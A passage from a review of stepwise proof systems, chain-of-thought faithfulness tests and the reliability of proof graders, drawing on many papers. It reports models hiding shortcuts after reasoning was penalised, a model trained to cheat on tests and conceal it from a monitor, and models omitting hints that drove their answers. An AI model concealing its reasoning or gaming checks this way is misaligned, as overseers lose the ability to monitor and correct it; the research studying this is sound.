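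Yang and colleagues' system, NLProofS, gives its step-writing model the statement to prove and uses a second model, the verifier, to catch invented steps. The verifier receives only the premises and conclusion of one step and returns a score between 0 and 1. To train it, Yang and colleagues took correct steps and spoiled them, for instance by removing a premise or swapping in an irrelevant one. NLProofS scores each step by averaging the verifier's score and the probability that the step-writing model assigns to the step.

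A proof is only as good as its weakest step:

```
score(conclusion) = min( score(step), score(premise 1), score(premise 2), ... )
```

Sentences from the passage score 1. If the three steps in Charlie's proof scored 0.99, 0.95 and 0.4, the whole proof would score 0.4, the lowest of the three, whatever their order. NLProofS keeps generating alternative steps and replaces a derivation whenever it finds a higher-scoring one. It can therefore abandon a bad early step, which ProofWriter and FaiRR can't do.

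Yang and colleagues tested NLProofS on EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 expert-written proofs about school science. With irrelevant sentences mixed into the premises, it matched the whole reference proof for 33.3% of questions, compared with 27.7% for the best earlier system. Most of the gain came from building the proof in single steps. In their own implementation, writing the proof all at once gave 27.1%, writing it step by step gave 31.8%, and adding the search raised this to 33.3%.

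Search helped more with validity, which exact matching measures poorly because experts can prove the same statement in several ways. Yang and colleagues checked 100 steps from each system by hand and found that 65% were valid without search and 77% with it, compared with 43% for the earlier system that generated the whole proof at once.

### What the design guarantees

In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, a follow-up to Selection-Inference, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) split validity into two requirements. The steps must be connected, meaning that each step uses only sentences from the passage or from earlier steps, and each inference must be correct. Their architecture enforces connection, apart from rare formatting failures, but they acknowledge that it can't guarantee correct inferences.

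The composer in FaiRR receives only the selected sentences as input. The inference module in Selection-Inference receives the selected sentences and some fixed examples, but nothing else. Each conclusion they generate therefore depends on premises that the reader can see. The final answer depends on those conclusions, so the proof is faithful by construction, and no experiment on the trained model is needed to show this.

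The conclusion may still not follow from the premises. Creswell and Shanahan removed all the facts from ProofWriter passages, leaving only the rules, so no valid derivation existed. A model that wrote proof and answer in one pass still got 61.2% of answers right, almost as many as with the facts. Their stepwise system correctly declined to answer 69.7% of the questions, but it answered the other 30% or so and was nearly always right (29.5% of all questions). Its inference module must have filled gaps in these cases, writing conclusions that the displayed premises didn't justify.

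The proof also doesn't show why the model chose each rule or fact. FaiRR's rule selector is a neural network that receives the question and the entire passage. It might plan the proof, or it might predict from the number of rules that Charlie is quiet and then pick steps that lead there, and the proof would be the same either way.

In Charlie's puzzle this does little harm, because valid steps from the passage can't prove something that doesn't follow from it. It matters more when the evidence conflicts. Creswell and colleagues describe a puzzle that asks what colour Greg the lion is, when the passage mentions one white lion and one green lion. If the system selects the white lion, it will infer that Greg is white. The reader can see which lion it used, but not why. In a hiring decision, a biased selector could choose only the unfavourable facts about a candidate, and every step from those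 facts could still be sound.

When iterative ProofWriter answers "false" because a statement isn't in its list, there is no proof to check, and the reader has to trust that the model didn't stop too early.

### Time and context length

Iterative ProofWriter proves everything it can from a passage before it processes the question. A passage in the depth-5 collection supports about ten conclusions on average and up to 21, so a typical puzzle takes about eleven runs, even if the answer is already in the passage. The passage also grows with every run, and a few puzzles reached T5's default input limit of 512 tokens.

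FaiRR was 3.5 times as fast as ProofWriter in Sanyal and colleagues' tests because it uses the question to choose relevant steps and gives its composer only a few sentences. Exhaustive search, however, produces a single list of conclusions that can answer every question about a passage.

Searching for better proofs also takes time. NLProofS averaged 4.4 seconds per problem with the search and 2.2 seconds without it, compared with 1.9 seconds for a proof written all at once. On depth-5 puzzles, Creswell and Shanahan's stepwise system did worse without search than a comparable system that wrote the whole proof in one pass, getting 38.4% of answers right against 44.6%. With a search over alternative steps, the stepwise system did better, at 63.4% against 56.8%. When the stepwise system failed, it usually gave no answer, and the answers it did give were almost always right.

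### Stepwise designs in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, general-purpose models reasoned well enough in writing that splitting the reasoning into steps no longer guaranteed an improvement. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) compared several methods on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On ProofWriter puzzles, Selection-Inference scored 68.0%, chain-of-thought prompting 73.5%, and the paper's own stepwise system 97.0%. Like Selection-Inference, that system restricts each inference to one rule and its accompanying facts, but it also stores every derived fact for reuse and backtracks from dead ends. The comparison suggests that single-step inference needs a good search procedure around it.

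Models that write all their reasoning in one pass still struggle with long chains. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, accuracy fell towards chance on puzzles beyond depth 10, although the puzzles fitted easily within the models' input limits. Deeper puzzles usually have longer passages, so the researchers varied depth and length separately. Increasing either one lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Stepwise designs can help with both, since each run handles one inference and may need only a few sentences.

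Small error rates add up over a long chain. With a 1% chance of error per step, a system will probably fail within about 100 steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that completed more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs, without a mistake. Several separate model runs attempted each step, and the system chose the result by vote.

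Voting corrects errors only if different runs tend to make different mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested models on a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a board, and gave them the winning strategy in advance. With isolated steps and voting, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 76% of attempts with 11 pieces per side, 16% with 12, and none with 13. It got most moves right every time but a few wrong more than half the time, so voting selected the wrong move. Because each run received only the current position, later runs could not detect the earlier mistake.

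They addressed this by making the steps less isolated. When the votes disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from neighbouring positions, and the system combines the predictions. This raised the success rate with 13 pieces to 76%. Proof systems such as FaiRR can have the same problem, because once they add a false conclusion to the passage, they treat it as true in every later step.

Other work restricts a model's input to keep out bias. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) includes a question about which of two coworkers, a woman and a man, is the stronger engineer. A separate run of the model compares their work with gender removed from the input, and a final run turns the result into an answer. But the final run also receives the original question, which includes their gender, and an instruction to rely only on the earlier result. Unlike FaiRR's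 composer, which can't use the rest of the passage, this model could ignore that instruction.

Single steps are also common in formal proof, where a program can check each one. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), that program is Isabelle. A small language model receives the available assumptions and the remaining goal, then suggests the next step. The researchers found that predicting one step at a time was more reliable than predicting several. Isabelle rejects any step that breaks its rules, so every accepted step is guaranteed to be valid, which FaiRR and Selection-Inference can't ensure. The model's reason for suggesting a step remains hidden.

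## Testing whether the answer depends on the written proof

FaiRR's answers have to depend on its proofs, because each of its three models receives only part of the text. Most language models in use today have no such restriction. They write free-form reasoning (a chain of thought) and then an answer, and their input always includes the question and everything they have written so far. Such a model may use its written steps, or it may answer from the question alone. Researchers test this by changing the written steps and checking whether the answer changes.

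### Four changes to Charlie's proof

Suppose a model writes, "Charlie is blue, so he is kind. He is kind, so he is young. He is big and young, so he is quiet. The answer is true."

In a truncation test, the experimenter cuts the text off after "he is kind" and asks for the answer immediately. If the model now answers "false", the missing steps made a difference. If it still answers "true", it didn't need to write them out. It may have settled on "true" before writing anything, or it may have made the last two inferences internally.

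In a corruption test, the experimenter changes the second sentence to "He is kind, so he is not young" and lets the model continue from there. If the model concludes that Charlie is not quiet, it used the false step. If it still concludes that he is quiet, it either ignored the step or noticed the error and repaired it. A model that repairs an error is at least reading its own proof, while a model that ignores one might have given the same answer after any text at all. (Training a model on corrupted reasoning is a different experiment, about what it learns from such text.)

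A paraphrase test rewords the steps without changing their meaning. If accuracy drops, the original wording may have encoded information that a human reader can't see. If accuracy stays the same, the exact wording didn't matter, but the answer may not depend on the steps at all. A truncation or corruption test is needed to check whether it does.

A hint test changes the prompt instead of the proof, for instance by adding that a teacher thinks the answer is "false". If the model switches to "false" and its reasoning never mentions the teacher, the reasoning leaves out a cause of the answer. If the reasoning does mention the teacher, it includes that influence but may leave out others. If the answer doesn't change, the test doesn't show whether the reasoning would mention a hint that affected the answer.

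### The first measurements

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues shortened, inserted mistakes into and paraphrased the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, averaging four sentences each. The table shows four of the sets. Its last two columns give the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

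| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. But on easy science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer whatever the researchers did to its reasoning.

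The logic questions show that a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. Mistakes in the reasoning changed 31% of the answers, but reasoning improved accuracy by only one percentage point.

Another model wrote the mistakes, and Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80% of them plausible. Some of the rest may not have been real mistakes, and those would give the model no reason to change its answer. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy. Replacing it with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering directly, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from the extra computation that a longer text allows.

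Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, the written reasoning mattered less as the models grew and as the sums became easier. This suggests that a model depends on its written steps mainly when it can't solve the problem without them. However, Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe the model's internal process, and they presented each test as ruling out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that the reasoning was faithful.

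*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied the same tests to models that break a question into subquestions. Corrupting their reasoning changed the answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought, which is consistent with the argument for the stepwise designs of FaiRR and Selection-Inference.

### Ignored errors and repaired errors

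Lanham and colleagues recorded only whether the answer changed. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, also classified how the model responded to the error. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The table gives the results for 21,238 continuations as percentages.

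| Questions | Accuracy before editing | Ignored the error | Repaired it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (exams) | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The distinction between ignoring and repairing an error is less reliable than it appears from these figures, because another language model sorted the continuations and its labels depended heavily on its instructions. Under four versions of the instructions, it labelled between 4% and 89% of the continuations that avoided the error as having ignored it. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 agreed 97% of the time, but their consensus matched the original labels for only 76%. Where they differed from those labels, they mostly thought the model had ignored an error that the judging model had labelled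 as repaired.

The last column is more reliable, because the two people agreed on every case of a followed error, but its figure for BIG-Bench Hard still seems too high. In a random subsample, they found that Gemma had followed 24% of the errors there, compared with 44% in the original labels. Even 24% is higher than the figures for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (none).

The arithmetic questions had altered numbers, while most of the others had false statements, so the type of error might explain the difference between the datasets. Jia and Mu therefore also altered numbers in the harder arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard. Gemma followed 64.5% of these errors, compared with 3.9% in school arithmetic. Among the MMLU subjects, which all use the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Gemma depended most on its written steps in the subjects where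 it was least accurate.

Gemma may ignore an error in a step even if the original step described its reasoning accurately. It might have worked out 24% of 30% internally and also written it down, making the written step accurate but unnecessary. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their test can't rule this out. They also tested only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, as did *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), so neither experiment shows how a model uses its reasoning when it gets a question wrong.

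A changed answer can also mislead, because a strange sentence in the middle of a proof might disrupt the model's output regardless of whether the original step mattered. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) guards against this by altering the model's internal states so that the answer should change to one particular value if it depends on the step, and counts only changes to that value. It also runs the usual text-editing test on the same questions to measure how far the two methods disagree.

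### Planted hints

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to MMLU questions and measured how often models described a cue's influence when it had affected their answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering), did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

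Other experiments gave very different rates. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that the rate at which reasoning models mentioned the hints they used was often below 20%, which Jia and Mu cite as evidence against relying on written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with planted hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The rate evidently depends on the hint as much as on the model, so a single percentage is a poor measure of how open a model is in general.

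The low rate for helpful hints is the more worrying one for readers of proofs. If a hint gives away the right answer, the model can write a valid proof of it, and nothing in the proof will look wrong. The proof still shows that the answer is correct, but it is not good evidence that the model can solve such puzzles without a hint.

Mentioning a hint isn't enough to show how the model used it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so a model could score about 75% by copying them. The researchers then changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the model's written reasoning. If changing the prompt changes the answer but changing the reasoning doesn't, the answer doesn't depend on what the model wrote about the hint. They report that several changes to training made the reasoning more faithful by this and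 other measures.

Reasoning can also be unfaithful without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might give the same answer to two questions when it can't be right for both, and justify it differently each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

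### What happens when trainers penalise the reasoning

If the rule-counting model described its method accurately, it might write, "There are many rules here, so the answer is probably true." A trainer could penalise such sentences. The model could avoid the penalty by learning to derive its answers, or by still counting rules but writing a standard proof. The second change may be much easier to learn, and it keeps whatever accuracy the counting brought. In that case, the proofs would look better but reveal less about how the model reaches its answers.

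*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, gives a general version of this warning. A model has little incentive to make its reasoning look good when trainers reward only the final output. Supervising the reasoning directly adds that incentive and may make the text less faithful. Such supervision might also teach models to reason in safer ways, so the paper doesn't reject it and calls for research on the trade-off.

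Google later reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that, during a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

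Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common during the run, so the model was still taking them. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, although the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

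Penalising long reasoning can have a similar but milder effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to reach correct answers with less reasoning. Another model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

They then tried to reverse the damage with a reward for reasoning that is informative about the output. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns

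```
           1       [      p(output | prompt, its own reasoning)       ]
reward = ------ log[ ------------------------------------------------ ]
         length    [ average of p(output | prompt, reasoning) over    ]
                   [ the reasoning from all the attempts              ]
```

where "length" is the length of the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average is 0.3, and the logarithm of 0.8/0.3 is about 1. If the reasoning were so generic that the output had the same probability after all four, the reward would be zero. A further constraint discourages the model from changing what a given piece of reasoning leads to, so that it can't easily invent a private code.

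This recovered 56% of the lost quality on the science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Anwar and colleagues also tried it on a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide this from a monitor, a program that checks its reasoning for cheating. The extra training raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The reward has a weakness as a way to get better proofs, because a sentence that states the answer without any argument is highly informative about the output.

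Proof supervision also influences what the model writes, because step labels reward steps that look correct to the annotator. Even if the annotator judges every step correctly, the proof may become a worse explanation of how the model reached its answer.

### Whether hard problems force the reasoning into the text

One reply to these results is that a model can ignore its written reasoning only when the problem is easy. Korbak and colleagues distinguish models that happen to reason in text from models that have to. The need to reason in text arises from the design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Results from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token, so a long enough chain of inferences, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the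 text. For example, a model that could make only two inferences per token would have to write down at least one intermediate conclusion to derive that Charlie is quiet.

The editing tests support this. Gemma followed errors far more often on hard arithmetic than on easy. The large model that Lanham and colleagues tested depended on its written reasoning most in algebra, where it could answer only 28% of questions without it.

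But the architecture guarantees only that some information passes through the text. Korbak and colleagues accept that the words could have meanings people can't decode, and that a model could write down harmless reasoning while doing other relevant reasoning internally. They think current models, having learned from human text, mostly use words as people do.

A model doesn't need a long derivation, even for a hard problem, if a hint gives away the answer or the model remembers a solution from training. It can then write out a derivation that it didn't use to reach the answer. As models improve, they can also do more of the reasoning internally, so they may no longer need to write out their steps for problems that once required it.

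Changes in architecture could have the same effect. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, published shortly before OpenAI released Astra, Kahn (2026) described a technique that runs some of a model's layers repeatedly, so that part of its reasoning never appears in words. Several of the critics Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

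Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that models' reasoning was becoming harder to read, but for reasons unrelated to architecture. *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (Lü, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports him as saying that the longest chain of sequential computation in frontier models, including Astra, was at most twice that of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. If so, Astra would still need written steps for a long proof, but it could do up to twice as much sequential computation as GPT-4 between one token and the next. A model that repeated its layers hundreds of times might need hardly any written steps.

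### Scratch work and the finished proof

Reasoning models usually write scratch work, where they try out ideas and abandon some of them, and then a solution for the reader. The argument about hard problems applies to the two together. If the model has already found the answer in its scratch work, that answer need not depend on the finished proof.

A certificate can leave out how the model found it. For example, the certificate for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The scratch work behind it might contain Euclid's algorithm or thirty failed guesses at the two multipliers. A reader who wants to know whether the model could handle larger numbers would learn much more from the scratch work.

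It therefore matters which text an experimenter edits. Jia and Mu also tested a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and changed only the steps after its scratch work. The model followed 5.1% of the errors in school arithmetic, 2.7% in MMLU and 16.8% in BIG-Bench Hard. They attribute these low rates to training that makes the model check itself. But if the scratch work stayed in the input, the model could also have taken the right answer from there. Its finished solutions would then have little effect on its answers, even if those answers depended completely on the scratch work.

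*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) edited the scratch work instead. The researchers chose questions with an expected answer, such as Einstein, and planted a reason to leave that answer out. Some reasons were mild, such as pseudo-scientific groups having co-opted Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as a hatred of humans. As the title indicates, the planted reasons affected the models' outputs, but the models didn't disclose them.

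Mathematical derivations can conceal influences in the same way. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares a model's ordinary solution to one problem from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with its solutions under three interventions. The derivation stayed valid each time and kept the same number of steps and logical structure, but the paper's overall measure of unfaithfulness rose from 0.05 to between 0.17 and 0.22. This one example shows that such a change is possible, but not how common it is.

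Publishing the scratch work would show readers more of the search behind a proof. But Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend it, because developers might then feel pressure to train the scratch work to look safe, which could make it as uninformative as the polished version.

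## How reliably people and models check proofs in ordinary language

A certificate's usefulness depends on how reliably its reader can check it. Anyone can check Charlie's proof in a minute, since it has three steps and every rule is in the passage. A competition proof in ordinary mathematical English may run to several pages, leave out steps that the writer considers obvious, and contain one false claim among fifty true ones. Experts misjudge perhaps one such proof in twenty. The best model graders come close to the experts on competition problems when they only have to judge whether a proof is correct, but they do worse on university mathematics, where they accept many bad proofs.

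### How often experts err

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Judges with olympiad experience marked 43% of the proofs as correct and the rest as incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time.

Agreement is not the same as accuracy, because two judges can agree on the wrong verdict. Suppose each judge is wrong with probability *p*, regardless of what the other does. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

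```
0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which simplifies to   p² − p + 0.048 = 0
and gives             p = (1 − √0.808) / 2 ≈ 0.05
```

So each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. (The equation's other solution, 95%, would mean that the judges were nearly always wrong.)

This estimate is probably too low, because the judges' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If one judge overlooks a subtle error, the other often will too, and the calculation then treats their agreement as correct. The judges also accepted bad proofs more often than they rejected good ones. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error. If overlooked errors explained every disagreement, and 57% of the double-graded proofs were bad, as in the whole corpus, each judge would have accepted about 9% of the bad proofs and rejected none of the good ones.

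Readers also can't rely on a model's answer to show when it has failed. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and 109 of those came from OpenAI's o3.

### Right answers with wrong proofs

Checking the final answer is much easier than checking the proof, but it is a poor substitute. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, both from 2025, got similar numbers of answers right on 112 competition problems with a definite final answer. When Dekoninck and colleagues also required a correct proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Ranking the two models by answers alone would have hidden most of the difference between them.

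*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports that about 34% of solutions with correct answers to school arithmetic problems failed automated checks, including checks of arithmetic and logical flow. Uesato and colleagues cited 14% for similar problems. The two figures are hard to compare because a program did the checking in the 2026 paper and may have rejected some sound solutions.

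### Models as graders

Expert time is scarce, so researchers increasingly use models to grade proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on 292 proofs from their corpus. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time, and 90.8% when it graded each proof five times and the majority decided, which is about as often as two human judges agree. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, matched only 61.4% of the time. Rejecting every proof would have matched more often, since 64% of the test proofs were incorrect.

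Four models graded both their own proofs and those of other models, and three of the four were least accurate when grading their own. For o3, accuracy was 76.9% on its own proofs and between 84.8% and 87.8% on those of the other three. A model's checks of its own proofs are therefore less reliable than its overall grading accuracy would suggest.

Most of these problems came from high-school competitions. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers university mathematics, with 272 problems in ten subjects and more than 1,300 proofs by five models. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. Seven models then graded the same proofs. The table gives results for three of these graders, in percent. The two approximate figures can be calculated from the others.

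| Grader | All proofs passed | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7 | | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1 | 38.0 | about 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2 | 39.6 | 12.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2 | 74.8 | about 2 |

Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest of the seven graders, passed more than a third of the proofs that experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', which Gonzalez and colleagues describe as the best alignment. But in that rate, the proofs it wrongly passed partly offset those it wrongly failed. It disagreed with the experts on about 21% of the proofs, compared with about 18% for GPT-5.2 Pro.

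The threshold makes the graders look somewhat worse than they are, because a proof that the experts scored at 0.75 and the model at 0.9 counts as a bad proof that the model passed. But the threshold can't fully explain the models' leniency, which remained when Gonzalez and colleagues asked them for a plain pass or fail.

The errors that graders miss tend to be in well-organised proofs. Experts marked proofs down for missing assumptions, false premises and steps that didn't follow, while the model graders often gave credit for a persuasive structure. In one problem about arbitrary graphs, for example, proof-writing models assumed that the graph was finite so that their induction would end. Two of the graders, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

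Leniency varied by subject. In combinatorics, those two graders scored proofs 0.36 and 0.30 higher than the experts did. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, apparently because they penalised proofs for omitting routine steps that experts accept leaving out.

A grader can also reject a proof for the wrong reason. On one topic in *GTBench* (2026), a test of graduate-level graph theory, experts mostly attributed the failures to invented claims, while the model grader attributed the same failures to a wrong choice of algorithm. The paper suggests that the grader has trouble with subtle errors about definitions in long proofs. The grader's verdict would still be right in such a case, but anyone using its comments to repair the proof would look for the wrong error.

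*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether graders notice errors by planting them in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This avoids having to find the errors first, as researchers must with proofs that models write naturally. The planted errors, such as applying a lemma without justifying it, should make a solution lose a particular number of points. The resulting dataset, Trojan-Bench, has 48 hand-made solutions with grades from 0 to 7.

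The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Two experts reached 0.76, giving the same grade to 58% of the solutions and grades within one point of each other to 85%. Models given the official solution and a marking scheme all scored below 0.70, and the best score without them was 0.53.

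Most of the models with detailed results were again too generous, even with the marking scheme. In a single pass, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which agreed most closely with the experts, was 0.7 points too strict.

Ospanov and colleagues made a model's grading more accurate by having it argue for each of the eight possible grades and then repeatedly judge how fair those arguments were. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its overgrading from 1.4 points to 0.3. But the method needs an official solution and a marking scheme, which nobody has for a new theorem.

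Models are not always lenient graders. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed with each other on the quality of 86.67% of students' solutions, while the graduate assistants agreed with a model on only 67.33%. The model often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also required more explicit reasoning and sometimes marked students down for departing from the instructor's approach. A grader influenced by presentation would be too harsh on students' proofs, which may be untidy but correct, and too lenient on model-written proofs, which are more likely to be tidy but wrong.

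### What an accepted proof is worth

A checker's accuracy doesn't tell a reader how far to trust an accepted proof. That also depends on how many of the proofs were good to begin with. Suppose a checker is right 90% of the time, on good and bad proofs alike, and receives 1,000 proofs:

| | 43% of proofs are good | 10% of proofs are good |
|---|---|---|
| Good proofs | 430 | 100 |
| Good proofs accepted | 387 | 90 |
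| Bad proofs | 570 | 900 |
| Bad proofs accepted | 57 | 90 |
| Share of accepted proofs that are good | 87% | 50% |

Both columns use the same checker. It wrongly accepts only a small share of bad proofs, but most attempts at the harder problems fail, so there it accepts as many bad proofs as good ones.

Real graders pass bad proofs more often than this. At the error rates in QEDBench, where about two thirds of the proofs were good, a proof that GPT-5.2 Pro passes has about an 83% chance of being good. A pass from Llama 4 Maverick raises the chance only from 68% to 73%, so it carries almost no information. If only 10% of the proofs were good and GPT-5.2 Pro kept the same error rates, four out of five proofs it passed would be bad.

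The share of good proofs can vary widely by subject. Experts passed all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs about ordinary differential equations but only 27.3% of its proofs in combinatorics. Some graders were also most lenient in combinatorics, so their approval was least reliable in the subject where readers most needed a dependable check.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong proof will be accepted. If a model can't solve a problem but writes eight different wrong proofs, and the 90% checker judges each one independently, the chance that the checker accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A second checker would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. In the right-hand column of the table, 81 good proofs and nine bad ones would pass both, which raises the share of accepted proofs that are correct from 50% to 90%. If both checkers overlook the same subtle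 errors, the second adds very little.

A model that can't reliably judge whether a proof is correct may still be able to tell which of two proofs is better. Dekoninck and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then choose one. Without selection, 26% of its proofs were correct. The share rose to 36% when it chose by judging each proof separately, and to 47% when it chose by comparing them in pairs. Comparison can't produce a correct choice when all eight proofs are wrong, and the chosen proof still needs to be checked.

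### Explanations that help people catch mistakes

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviewed experiments on 29 tasks in which people made decisions with advice and explanations from an AI system. The person and the system together did better than either one alone in all five tasks where, by the paper's classification, the explanation let people verify the answer. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks. In those three, the combination also did better when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

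One of the five successful tasks was to decide whether a maze has a way through. If the system highlights a path, a person can trace it and confirm the answer. In most of the unsuccessful tasks, the explanation showed which features had influenced the system, such as particular words in a review that might be fake. Such an explanation tells people something about how the system reached its verdict, but it doesn't give them a way to check whether the review is fake.

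Fok and Weld conclude that, for this purpose, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful, though they accept that faithful explanations may help someone who is debugging a system. Their distinction between faithful explanations and checkable ones is close to that between explanations and certificates, and it favours proofs, which exist to be checked. But writing out an argument isn't enough to make it checkable, since one of the tasks they classed as offering no verification was logical reasoning with written rationales. They also sorted the experiments after the results were known, which weakens the support for their theory. A stronger test would be to predict, from the explanation alone, whether it will help.

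Explanations that people can't verify may do harm, because they tend to increase trust in an answer whether or not it is right. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites an experiment by Si and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. It also cites work by Saunders and colleagues in which criticism written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

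A critique points out possible mistakes in an answer, whereas an explanation usually defends it. Partway through the Open Proof Corpus project, the judges began to receive a summary of each proof from o4-mini that flagged possible gaps but gave no verdict. They reported that this made them faster and better at finding errors. Their verdicts agreed with o4-mini's own about as often as before, which suggests that the summaries hadn't simply biased them towards the model's opinion.

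### Training models to write solutions that people can check

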